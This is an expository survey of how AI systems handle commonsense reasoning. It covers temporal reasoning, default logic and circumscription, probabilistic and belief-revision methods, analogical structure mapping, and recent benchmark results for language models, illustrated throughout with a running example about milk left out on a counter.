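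Davis and Marcus's inference about Mozart and Beethoven needs a slightly more general method. Mozart was born first, so Mozart-birth < Beethoven-birth. He also died younger, so Mozart-death − Mozart-birth < Beethoven-death − Beethoven-birth. Adding the two inequalities cancels both births and leaves Mozart-death < Beethoven-death. The second inequality compares two durations and so involves four times, which one arrow cannot represent, although any solver for linear inequalities can handle it. If the ages are known, arrows are enough. Mozart died before turning 36 and Beethoven lived to at least 56, so the route from Beethoven's death through the two births to Mozart's death has length −56 + 0 + 36 = −20, which means Mozart died more than twenty years before Beethoven.

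### Events that start and end fluents

The calculation for the milk assumed that the carton stayed where it was. The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, supplies that assumption. A programmer lists which events happened and when, and which fluents each sort of event starts or ends. One axiom then covers every fluent:

HoldsAt(f, t) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t ∧ ¬∃e′, t₂ [Happens(e′, t₂) ∧ Terminates(e′, f, t₂) ∧ t₁ ≤ t₂ < t]

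Here ← means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬∃ means "there is no". In words, a fluent f holds at time t if an earlier event e started it and no event e′ has ended it since.

Taking the milk out starts the fluent "the milk is on the counter", and putting it away ends it. If the only recorded event is taking the milk out at 8:00, a program that checks 18:00 finds that starting event and no ending event, so it concludes that the milk is still there. If a user adds that someone put the milk away at noon, the program drops the conclusion. If the user then adds that someone took it out again at 17:45, the program again concludes that the milk is on the counter at 18:00, but this time because of the 17:45 event, so the milk has been out for fifteen minutes rather than ten hours.

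The program assumes that an event did not happen if it has no record of it. This default makes its reasoning nonmonotonic. The Yale shooting problem, which a later section explains, showed researchers that such a default is hard to state safely in logic. Without the default, a programmer would have to state everything that each event does not change, including that taking out the milk does not turn on the oven. Allen complained that in the situation calculus, an older formalism, a program must prove again at each new moment that a fact is still true. He wanted a program to conclude by default that a car left in a car park this morning is still there, even though someone may have towed it.

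Davis and Marcus consider the event calculus better suited to narratives and the situation calculus, in which time branches into alternative futures, better suited to planning. Neither settles how events at different levels affect one another, a question to which researchers had no good general answer in 2015. For instance, the same evening may include "getting to know my partner's parents", "cooking dinner for four", "chopping a zucchini" and a single cut through the zucchini. A good general account would explain why slicing off a finger during that cut would spoil the evening with the parents.

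### From sentences to inequalities

Davis and Marcus (2015) based their judgement that temporal reasoning was "largely solved" on procedures like these, which give the right answer whenever they start from the right facts. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017) described time as the only commonsense domain in which representing the knowledge was nearly solved. Neither judgement covered extracting the facts from text.

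One of Davis's examples is a passage in which the Mona Lisa is hanging in its usual place on the evening of Sunday, 20 August 1911, and is gone when the Louvre reopens on Tuesday morning. Once a program has represented "on the wall" as a fluent that is true on Sunday evening and false on Tuesday morning, it can easily conclude that something ended the fluent in between. But first it has to recognise "hanging in her usual place" as a statement about a fluent, link "Tuesday morning" to the Sunday before it, and understand that "vanished" is a figure of speech. The reader also has to infer the theft, which the passage never mentions.

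Practical systems therefore used temporal reasoning sparingly. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used it to some extent to discard answers whose dates did not fit. According to Davis and Marcus, attempts to apply the event calculus to ordinary texts had only limited success.

### How long things usually take

Even with perfect inequalities, a program cannot tell whether ten hours is a long time for milk. That requires *temporal common sense*, the knowledge of how long things usually last, how often they happen and at what time of day. People rarely write such facts down because readers already know them, for example that a speech usually lasts less than nine hours.

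*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, a dataset for testing temporal commonsense. It covers five topics: duration, frequency, typical time, the usual order of events, and whether a state is lasting. Crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote a question that the sentence alone could not answer. The researchers then generated extra candidate answers automatically, and kept a candidate only if four people agreed on whether it was likely. The dataset has 1,893 questions and 13,225 question-answer pairs. A question could have several acceptable answers, and a system scored an exact match only if it judged every candidate for that question correctly.

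The best system, a version of Google's language model BERT that first converted expressions such as "30 months" to "2.5 years", scored 42.7%. One expert scored 75.8% on a sample of 100 questions. For the length of a company chairman's speech, BERT rightly accepted "30 minutes" and "1 hour" and rejected "twenty seconds", but also accepted "9 hours". Zhou and colleagues concluded that BERT had linked speeches with the words "minutes" and "hours" without inferring a range of plausible lengths.

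One remedy is to collect the scarce facts deliberately. *TComQA* (Nair, Sankar and Pal, 2025) used language models to extract temporal common sense from chat summaries and news stories. The extracted facts had a precision above 80% when crowdworkers checked them, and a model trained on them did better than one trained on an existing set of temporal questions.

### What language models can now do

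Language models have improved most at the part of temporal reasoning that Allen formalised. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on nine formal systems for reasoning about space and time, including Allen's. Each prompt defined the relations and posed one problem, such as which relations are possible between x and z when x is during y and y is before z. Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

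Allen's system was the subject of 195 of the questions, 169 of them on composition. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering, got 193, 193 and 192 right in three runs. Only one of its seven errors across those runs was on a composition question. The other six were on questions about which relations can change directly into which others when an interval shifts or stretches.

Models seem to do much better when they work through the problem. GPT-5.1 produced an average of 24 word fragments per question and scored 22% on the benchmark, whereas GPT-5 produced over 4,000 and scored 90%. Allen's composition table is famous, so a model might have memorised it. Cohn and Blackwell tested this on an earlier OpenAI model, o1, by replacing the names of the relations with invented words, and its accuracy generally changed little. Its accuracy fell when they described the relations with diagrams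 made of typed characters instead of sentences.

Reading the relations out of a story remains much harder. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, with a median of 17 events each. Five models had to label every pair of events with one of Allen's thirteen relations. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and averages a model's performance over the relations, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.270.

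Much of that poor result comes from formatting errors. The models often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row of the grid, and the scoring program then discarded the whole row. DeepSeek gave usable answers for only 60% of the pairs, but 75% of those answers were right, compared with 59% for always guessing "before". On passages with 8 to 15 events, 82% of its answers were right.

The remaining errors mostly came from misreading the story. When DeepSeek got a pair of distant events wrong, it had the correct premises for a one-step composition in only 4.4% of cases. It got almost all partial overlaps and many flashbacks wrong. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the story or only the accompanying list gave events out of order, but fell to 74% when both did.

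These results fit Davis and Marcus's 2015 distinction between calculating with temporal facts and extracting them from text. But the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers labelled the stories themselves and had not measured how often two labellers agree. In 32 stories their labels contradicted one another because they had treated "meets" as transitive. If A meets B and B meets C, then A is before C and does not meet it. Leaving those stories out raised DeepSeek's score only to 0.290. The experiment cost about nine dollars in model fees, so it gives little idea of how the most expensive models would perform.

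Newer models also contradict themselves less. In 2023, *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* reported that at least 27% of predictions by models including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 were incoherent. DeepSeek gave incompatible answers for the two directions of a pair in only 0.3% of the cases that Sakhawat and colleagues could check. The tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A quarter of DeepSeek's usable answers were still wrong, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

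### Date arithmetic and everyday durations

A date can be worked out exactly from rules, but knowing how long a speech lasts depends on experience of ordinary life. The rules can be awkward. For example, milk left out from 22:00 to 8:00 on the night the clocks go forward has been out for nine hours, not ten.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests this sort of calculation with clock changes, time zones and week numbers. Answers must match the correct one exactly to count. The paper also tests the same seven small models on TimeDial, a 2021 test in which a model chooses plausible time expressions to fill gaps in everyday conversations, and on Test of Time, which combines temporal logic with arithmetic. The table gives the results for four of the models. Its clock-and-calendar figures come from 500 realistically worded questions.

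| Model | TimeDial (everyday time sense) | Test of Time | Clock and calendar arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92.9% | 66.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.9% | 32.0% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4 | 89.4% | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.6% | 16.2% | 10.2% |

All four models do far better on TimeDial, which tests everyday time sense, than on at least one of the exact tests. Part of the gap comes from the format, because TimeDial is multiple choice and the other two tests penalise badly formatted answers. TimeDial is also old enough for its answers to have entered the models' training text. But the gap between Qwen's 82% and 10% is hard to explain by formatting alone. Extra training on clock and calendar questions helped less than it first appeared to. Models that scored 75% to 87% on computer-generated questions scored only 37% to 45% on realistic ones.

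Many benchmarks use a related division between temporal arithmetic and "temporal semantics", the understanding of before-and-after and causal relations. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) examined this division by training six small models on one category at a time. Scores rose by 7 to 23 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on a different dataset in the same category. A trial with a larger model gave small and mixed gains.

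Abbood and colleagues also rated the questions on 18 abilities and tracked which abilities improved with training. Knowledge, including customary everyday knowledge, improved more than quantitative or logical reasoning. Training on hard mathematical and logical problems unrelated to time did not change temporal scores. They conclude that current benchmarks "largely reward models for remembering how time typically works". If so, a high score on a test of temporal reasoning may reflect knowledge of defaults more than skill with inequalities. But their two categories do not correspond to date arithmetic and typical durations, so the study does not show whether a network learns those two separately.

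A small experiment suggests that models' sense of duration can be coarse. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) had models predict which of two tasks would take them longer to complete. They were almost always right on random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb, they scored between 46% and 58%, close to chance. Five of those pairs differed by less than 5%, too little for any reasonable estimate to separate. The more telling errors came when a task's label made it sound more complex than it was, and the models systematically picked the wrong task.

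## Plausible inference: conclusions that may have to be withdrawn

A cook who finds that milk has stood in a warm kitchen for ten hours can plausibly infer that it has spoiled, but the time alone does not prove it, and the cook may have to withdraw the conclusion. Davis and Marcus name seven forms of plausible inference and add that there are others.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Using unreliable data | A forgetful housemate says that the milk went back in the refrigerator at noon, so it probably did. |
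| Using rules that are likely but not certain | Most trains on this line run late, so the next one will probably be late. |
| Relying on a default | The café opens on weekdays, so it is open today unless there is a notice on the door. |
| Assuming that one's information is complete | A travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and tells the client that there is none. |
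| Reasoning from missing information | A woman would know about an older brother if she had one. She knows of none, so she has none. |
| Reasoning from similar cases | The cream curdled last summer, so the milk has probably gone off too. |
| Reasoning from typical cases | A friend mentions a new dog, and the listener assumes that it barks. |

The examples of the travel agent and the brother come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), and the two inferences are easy to confuse. The agent trusts the database to list every flight, and so concludes that an unlisted flight does not exist. The woman has no such list, but concludes that she has no brother because she would almost certainly have heard of one.

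Two families of theory cover most of these forms. In one, a reasoner accepts a conclusion outright until something contradicts it, and in the other, the reasoner gives every conclusion a probability. Both need a way to handle exceptions to everyday rules.

### The qualification problem

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that all milk left in a warm kitchen for a day spoils. Sealed long-life milk doesn't, so the programmer adds an exception. Then someone mentions a carton packed in ice, and then a plastic toy carton. There is always another exception. Even a complete list would be little use, because a program using ordinary logic would have to prove that none of the exceptions applied, including the ice and the toy, before it could conclude that the milk would spoil.

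McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on the *qualification problem*. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that included many of them would be almost impossible to apply.

### Default logic

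The logician Raymond Reiter's answer was a new type of rule that a reasoner can use without checking for exceptions first. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described it in a technical report, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the work in 1980. A default rule has three parts:

(prerequisite : justification) / conclusion

A reasoner who believes the prerequisite, and believes nothing that contradicts the justification, may accept the conclusion. For the milk, the rule could be:

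(the milk stood out all day : it has spoiled) / it has spoiled

Reiter defined the conclusions that a reasoner may reach by means of an *extension*, a complete set of beliefs that the facts and defaults support. Finding one works like this:

1. Guess the whole set of beliefs, and call it E.
2. Start again from the known facts alone.
3. Add whatever follows logically from the set so far. Also add the conclusion of any default whose prerequisite is in the set so far and whose justification E does not contradict.
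4. Repeat step 3 until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

If the only fact is that the milk stood out all day, the right guess for E consists of that fact, the conclusion that the milk has spoiled, and whatever follows from them. Nothing in E contradicts the justification, so the default adds "it has spoiled" and the result matches the guess. Suppose the cook then learns that this is sealed long-life milk, and knows that such milk does not spoil in a day. It follows by logic alone that the milk has not spoiled. This contradicts the justification, so the default no longer applies, even though the rule about spoiling does not mention long-life milk.

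The guess is necessary because a default's use depends on everything the reasoner ends up believing, including conclusions not yet drawn. Some sets of rules therefore have no extension. One example is the perverse default "if nothing contradicts the milk's being good, conclude that it is not good". If E contains "not good", the default cannot apply, and nothing else supports that conclusion. If E does not contain it, the default applies and adds it. In Reiter's logic, a set of rules always has at least one extension if every default's justification is the same as its conclusion, as in the ordinary milk rule.

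A default theory may have more than one extension, as in the *Nixon diamond*. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Either default can apply first, and whichever does blocks the other. One extension therefore contains "Nixon is a pacifist" and the other contains "Nixon is not a pacifist".

Logicians offer two policies for such cases. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one, and so concludes both that he is and that he isn't. The credulous policy seems absurd for forming beliefs, but it can help someone who wants to see every defensible option before choosing.

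Some conflicts between defaults have an obvious answer. Birds usually fly, penguins usually do not, and a penguin is a bird. People conclude that a penguin probably does not fly, following the *specificity principle*, under which the more specific rule about penguins overrides the general rule about birds. Reiter's original logic gives two extensions here too, so the philosopher John Horty (2007) added a ranking of the defaults. When two conflict, the higher-ranked one overrides the lower. A ranking can also reflect the reliability of a source, or the legal convention that a later law overrides an earlier one.

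Specificity does not settle whether penguins, as exceptional birds, have other typical bird features. A very cautious reasoner might doubt that they have wings. Robert Koons suggests looking at causes. Strong forelimb muscles go with flying, so a penguin's failure to fly is a reason to doubt that it has them, but not to doubt that it has other typical features of birds. A program that followed this advice would need causal knowledge as well as defaults.

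Default logic's main weakness is that it has no degrees of belief. A rule with one exception in a million has the same form as a rule with one exception in ten. If a conclusion rests on a chain of ten defaults, and each holds nine times out of ten when the earlier ones have held, the chain holds only about 35% of the time. In default logic, that conclusion still has the same status as the first step.

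A default also cannot just mean "more likely than not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about vegans, which can be shown with small numbers. Suppose nine of twelve vegans are environmentalists, and six of those nine avoid palm oil, but none of the other three do. Most vegans are then environmentalists, and most vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, but only half of the vegans avoid it. A reasoner who chained the two defaults would conclude that a given vegan avoids palm oil, and would have only an even chance of being right. Some theorists fix this by reading a default as a probability extremely close to 1, but that excludes many everyday rules.

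Default logic is also hard to compute. In the standard logic of mathematics, a program that searches long enough will find a proof of any conclusion that follows. A program that uses defaults must also establish that nothing contradicts a rule's justification, and no procedure can do this in every case.

### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's own solution to the qualification problem was *circumscription*. The programmer writes that milk left out all day spoils unless it is abnormal in some way. The reasoner then assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Given no other facts about a carton of milk left out all day, it treats the milk as normal and concludes that it has spoiled. If the programmer adds that sealed long-life milk is abnormal in this respect, the rule no longer covers that milk.

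In symbols, if A(P) stands for the facts, with P the set of abnormal things, circumscription adds a second condition:

A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P]

This means that the facts hold for P and that no smaller set Q would satisfy them.

McCarthy illustrated the need for this assumption with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. An awkward solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, the solver suggests a helicopter. On hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Circumscription excludes the bridge, the helicopter and the sea monster because nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge requires them to exist. McCarthy added that for people standing beside a real river, the absence of a bridge would be only a hypothesis.

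Circumscription has computational problems of its own. Its formula refers to all possible sets of things, so it requires second-order logic, where no proof procedure can find every valid conclusion. Like default logic, it doesn't represent degrees of plausibility.

### Probability

A probability can express how strongly the cook should expect the milk to be bad. In an invented example, someone records 100,000 evenings on which people reached for a carton of milk.

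| | Milk has spoiled | Milk is still good |
|---|---|---|
| All evenings | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Carton stood out all day | 900 | 100 |
| Carton stood out all day and is sealed long-life milk | 1 | 79 |

Before knowing anything about this carton, the cook should give spoilage a probability of 2%. Learning that it stood out all day changes that by Bayes' rule, this time with the denominator written out:

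P(spoiled | out) = P(out | spoiled) × P(spoiled) / [P(out | spoiled) × P(spoiled) + P(out | good) × P(good)]

= (0.45 × 0.02) / (0.45 × 0.02 + 0.00102 × 0.98) = 0.009 / 0.010 = 90%

Then the cook reads the label and finds that this is sealed long-life milk. The starting probability is now 90%. Among cartons that stood out all day, 1 in 900 of the spoiled ones and 79 in 100 of the good ones are sealed long-life milk:

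P(spoiled | out and long-life) = (0.0011 × 0.90) / (0.0011 × 0.90 + 0.79 × 0.10) = 0.001 / 0.080 = 1.25%

Repeating the calculation handles the exception, as it did with the groom's confession, and the resulting probability also helps people make decisions. Most people would drink milk that had a 1% chance of being spoiled, but someone with a weakened immune system might throw it away. With default logic, both would conclude only that the milk has not spoiled.

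But nobody has counted cartons like this. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a carton and its kitchen make more than a million combinations, and a full table would need a probability for each. Bayesian networks need fewer probabilities because they record which facts directly influence which others. According to Floridi and colleagues, they can compute the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. Medical records can be used to estimate the probabilities in that case, but most households keep no records about milk.

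Using ranges partly solves this. If at least 90% of cartons left out all day were in a warm kitchen, and at least 90% of those spoiled, then at least 81% of the cartons left out all day spoiled. However, the guaranteed minimum falls with every step of inference.

Even when all the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule does not supply the hypotheses, as the horse's head scene showed. McCarthy thought that nonmonotonic reasoning has to come first, because people settle on the normal reading of the river puzzle, with no bridge and no monster, before they consider how likely a monster might be. A probabilist could set aside a small probability for "something else", which would stop the reasoner from being certain but would not help the cook think of long-life milk.

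### Taking back a belief, and choosing an explanation

Sometimes the cook loses information instead of gaining it. Suppose a housemate says, "I put the milk away at noon," and later adds, "Actually, I may be thinking of yesterday." The cook should stop believing that the milk went back at noon, but should not conclude that it stayed out. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, trace this distinction to the AGM theory of *belief revision*, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In this theory, to *revise* is to accept a new fact and give up whatever conflicts with it, while to *contract* is to drop a belief without adopting its opposite.

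Withdrawing a belief correctly requires a record of why each belief is held. In 1979, Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that track the justifications for beliefs as assumptions change. Suppose a cook thinks the milk is bad both because a housemate said so and because it smells sour. If the housemate takes back the remark, the smell is still a sufficient reason to think the milk is bad.

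*Inference to the best explanation*, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman popularised in 1965, extends abduction by comparing several explanations. The reasoner judges them on criteria such as simplicity, fit with background knowledge and how much they explain, then tentatively accepts the best. In an example from Floridi and colleagues, there are footprints by the window and a laptop is missing. A burglary and a friend who borrowed the laptop would both explain this, but a broken lock would favour burglary. A message from the friend apologising for taking the laptop would reverse that conclusion. The method needs no numbers, but there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against how much an explanation accounts for.

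### Whether language models withdraw the right conclusions

A sensible reasoner gives up a conclusion when its support fails and keeps it when enough support remains. Researchers have tested for several years whether language models give up conclusions when they should. In *Belief Revision* (2024), for example, a model might first conclude that a woman would study late in the library. It was then given a further condition, that she would study there if the library stayed open, and had to decide whether the conclusion still held.

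For *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", so that models could not answer from memory. Each conversation began with some rules and facts and then added one fact at a time. After each addition, the model had to say whether a given conclusion followed. A program computed the correct answers.

Nearly all of the nine models handled supporting facts better than facts that defeated their previous answer. On default rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its answer, but only 3.5% when one defeated it. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but correctly changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. It had almost none of this difficulty when the rules concerned properties that a subcategory inherits from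 a broader category.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the mismatch as a model knowing something but failing to output it. Their follow-up weakens that reading. When they asked about the new fact's effect before the main question, most of the models they retested became much worse at labelling it. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, correct labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The high scores in the original order may therefore be partly because the models had just worked on the main question.

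Park and colleagues found the opposite error. When the user withdrew one reason for a conclusion, models often abandoned the conclusion even though another reason still supported it. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and is chosen. The user then withdraws B's priority. The answer should stay B if B also has the highest score, and change otherwise. Ten openly available models all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

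Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on the unchanged answers by 8.6 percentage points on this task, but by only 3.2 points on average across four tasks. In *DeltaLogic* (2026), small models also failed after slight changes to the premises, some by keeping their old answers and others by answering "unknown".

Surface cues may explain why models revise their conclusions too rarely in *DERELAB* and too readily in the other test. A new fact in *DERELAB* may defeat an early link in a chain of inferences without mentioning the conclusion, whereas the withdrawn statement "B has priority" names the candidate whose selection is in doubt. Neither team tested this explanation.

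Models usually do better on these tasks when they reason before answering. Park and colleagues found that a short written explanation raised accuracy on the unchanged answers from 46.7% to 74.5%. On the default rules in *DERELAB*, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a 67-point gap between supporting and defeating facts, which extended thinking reduced to about one point. But GPT-5-mini also had a 67-point gap, even though it reasoned before answering.

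Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Nixon diamond and the penguin. Several leading models did well. But for models that scored above 75% when answering directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11% on average, although the effect varied widely.

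The answer key may explain part of the drop. In one question, the rule is that adults have driving licences, Mary has none, and the model must say whether one can defeasibly infer that she is not an adult. The accepted answer is yes, because defeasible inferences need not be certain. A model that reasons carefully may answer no because many adults don't drive. Kirkpatrick and Sterken used experts' judgements as their standard and acknowledge that people often resist some of these inferences. They found that most models either confused defeasible with deductive inference or treated "adults have driving licences" as a claim about all adults.

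Models do worse on harder problems. For *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) built 1,440 problems in which arguments attack and defend one another, and a symbolic program checks every answer. One task is to predict which claims change status after an update, and another is to add material that defeats an accepted claim. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% of the problems completely, with 57.5% on the simplest third and 35.0% on the most complex. These problems are closer to legal argument than to deciding about milk, and they supply every relevant rule, whereas a cook has to remember unprompted that long-life milk is different.

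Training improves these skills, though not always beyond the tasks a model trained on. Deveci and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, whenever the symbolic program accepted its answers. The share of new problems it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, with gains on problem types and difficulty levels absent from its training, but it improved on only some of thirteen outside tests. Park and colleagues also got large gains on the tasks they trained for, but models trained only to choose candidates by priority and score improved much less, and less consistently, on other kinds of problem.

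## Analogical reasoning: carrying structure from one case to another

To distrust the milk because of the cream, the cook needs a way to decide which facts about the cream should also hold for the milk.

### Matching relations, not features

An analogy depends on shared relations, so the simplest method, counting shared features, fails. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) showed this with arithmetic in *Structure-Mapping*. The analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

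Gentner calls the better-known case the *base* and the case to be understood the *target*. A fact about one thing, such as "the sun is yellow", is an *attribute*, and a fact that links two or more things, such as "the planet revolves around the sun", is a *relation*. A *higher-order relation* links whole statements, as "causes" does. Her theory has three rules for carrying facts from base to target:

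1. Discard attributes.
2. Try to keep relations.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations, over isolated ones. This is the *systematicity principle*.

The third rule explains why people who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, but not that it is hotter. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass belongs to the system of facts that explains why the planet revolves around the sun and not the other way around.

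None of these rules refers to a particular subject. A learner who hears that heat is like water might know that a vessel of water has a lid and that water flows out through a puncture. The learner should carry over the fact about the puncture, because it describes a cause and its effect, and infer that heat escapes from a house through a gap.

Gentner's theory also separates analogy from other comparisons:

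| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The milk is like the cream |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

The milk and the cream are alike in both ways, so Gentner would class the comparison as literal similarity. The horse and the studio head in *The Godfather* share mainly their relation to Hagen, so that comparison is an analogy in the strict sense. Gentner treats the difference as one of degree, and the same matching process applies to both.

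There is some evidence that people follow these rules. When Gentner asked people to explain comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies they had explained with the most relational information. According to Gentner's encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025), researchers broadly agree that people match relations and pair objects by their roles, but still disagree about whether analogies involving causes need a separate process.

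### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. It takes two descriptions and returns the possible ways of aligning them, each with a score and a list of new inferences. Suppose someone records the two cases like this, with a freshly poured glass of water also standing near the milk:

| The cream last summer | The kitchen today |
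|---|---|
| stood-warm(cream, afternoon) | stood-warm(milk, ten hours) |
| in(cream, jug) | in(milk, carton) |
| | in(water, glass) |
| white(cream) | white(milk) |
| cause[stood-warm(cream, afternoon), curdled(cream)] | |

The program first finds local matches. It pairs statements that use the same relation, so it pairs the two "stood-warm" statements, and it pairs "in(cream, jug)" with both "in(milk, carton)" and "in(water, glass)". It then pairs the things that fill the same places in those statements, so the cream may correspond to the milk or to the water. "White" produces no match because the program's rules for analogy exclude isolated attributes.

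**Consistent groups.** The program next combines local matches into the largest groups that satisfy two conditions. Each thing may have only one counterpart, and if two statements match, the things they mention must match too. The cream cannot be both the milk and the water, so there are two groups:

- Group A pairs the cream with the milk, the afternoon with the ten hours and the jug with the carton.
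- Group B pairs the cream with the water and the jug with the glass.

**New inferences.** In the cream's record, a "cause" statement sits above the matched statement "stood-warm". The milk's record has no such statement, so for group A the program copies it across, replacing each thing by its counterpart:

cause[stood-warm(milk, ten hours), curdled(milk)]

This means that the milk has curdled because it stood warm for ten hours. "Curdled" is an attribute, but the program carries it over because it is part of a causal statement. Group B produces no inference, because nothing in the cream's record connects being in a jug with anything else. If the record also said that the warmth made bacteria grow in the cream, the program would add an unnamed counterpart of the bacteria to the milk's record.

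**Scoring.** The program gives each matched pair of statements some evidence of its own, 0.5 for using the same relation, and passes 80% of a pair's score down to the pairs beneath it. Two pieces of evidence *a* and *b* combine as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Using only these rules and leaving out the program's smaller adjustments, each matched pair of statements scores 0.5 and passes on 0.4. The pairing of cream with milk receives 0.4 from two statements, which makes 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Adding everything up gives:

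- Group A: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.64 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.44
- Group B: 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.30

The program applies the systematicity principle by passing scores downwards. A match receives evidence from every level of shared relations above it, so an isolated match receives none this way.

The paper's example compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The program's input included the fact that the pressure difference caused the water to flow. For the coffee, the input included the facts that it was hotter than the ice cube and that heat flowed, but not that one caused the other. The best alignment, which scored 6.99, paired pressure with temperature, and from it the program inferred that the temperature difference caused the heat to flow. Another alignment, which paired temperature with the diameter of the containers, scored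 3.94 and produced no inference. The lowest-scoring alignment paired the water with the coffee because both are liquids with flat tops.

The program usually took a few seconds, but it could become extremely slow on long lists of unconnected facts that repeat the same relation. Its results also depend heavily on the wording of the records, because relations must match exactly. If the milk's record said "left-out" where the cream's says "stood-warm", the program would miss the connection that matters to the cook.

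### Why the inference is never guaranteed

Now suppose the carton contains unopened long-life milk. The record of how it stood is the same, so the program produces the same alignment, score and inference, but the inference is now false. Adding "sealed(milk)" to the record changes nothing, because the cream's record has no matching statement. Even a full explanation of why sealed milk keeps would not stop the program from proposing that the milk has curdled. Its weak check for contradictions rejects an inference that reverses a known fact, such as "the planet is heavier than the sun" when the sun is already recorded as heavier, but the program does not reason about whether long-life milk can curdle.

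This limit is deliberate. Falkenhainer and colleagues call each inference "only a surmise", to be tested by other means, and Gentner argued in 1983 that a theory that allowed only plausible conclusions would leave analogy unable to convey anything new. Her 2025 article describes the testing as a separate stage. The inference must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what the reasoner knows about the target and, when there is a goal, should be relevant to it. For the long-life milk, the second test requires the knowledge about exceptions described in the previous section.

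The alignment can still help the cook find the problem, because it pairs the open jug with the sealed carton, and people tend to notice differences between things that play the same role in two cases. But the alignment alone doesn't show that the seal matters.

Blass and Forbus also applied the program to everyday questions in *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*. They gave it 32 small cases, each a few connected facts, and let it draw one analogy after another, building on its earlier inferences. One question was whether a mother called an ambulance because her son had lost his cat or because he had fallen out of bed. The program used three cases: people call ambulances when someone they love is hurt, mothers love their sons, and falling out of bed hurts.

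The system answered six of seven questions correctly, and the ambulance question only after the researchers removed some unnecessary facts about who owned what. It also produced the possible explanation that the harm was a loud concert that had hurt someone's ears. The researchers kept all such inferences apart from the known facts, because any of them could be wrong. The test shows that the method can work but not how far it extends, because there were only seven questions, and the cases were written for their topics and partly corrected by hand.

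### Two rival accounts

*Case-based reasoning* grew out of the informal tradition of Schank's scripts, and Janet Kolodner's 1993 book *Case-Based Reasoning* is a standard account of it. A program stores past problems with their solutions, finds one that resembles the new problem, adapts its solution and stores the result as a new case. The main work is finding and adapting cases, usually within one field such as cookery or law. A program may judge resemblance by a list of features that its designer chose. In the cream example, a case-based program would look up what happened to the cream and adjust for the longer time, without aligning two systems of relations.

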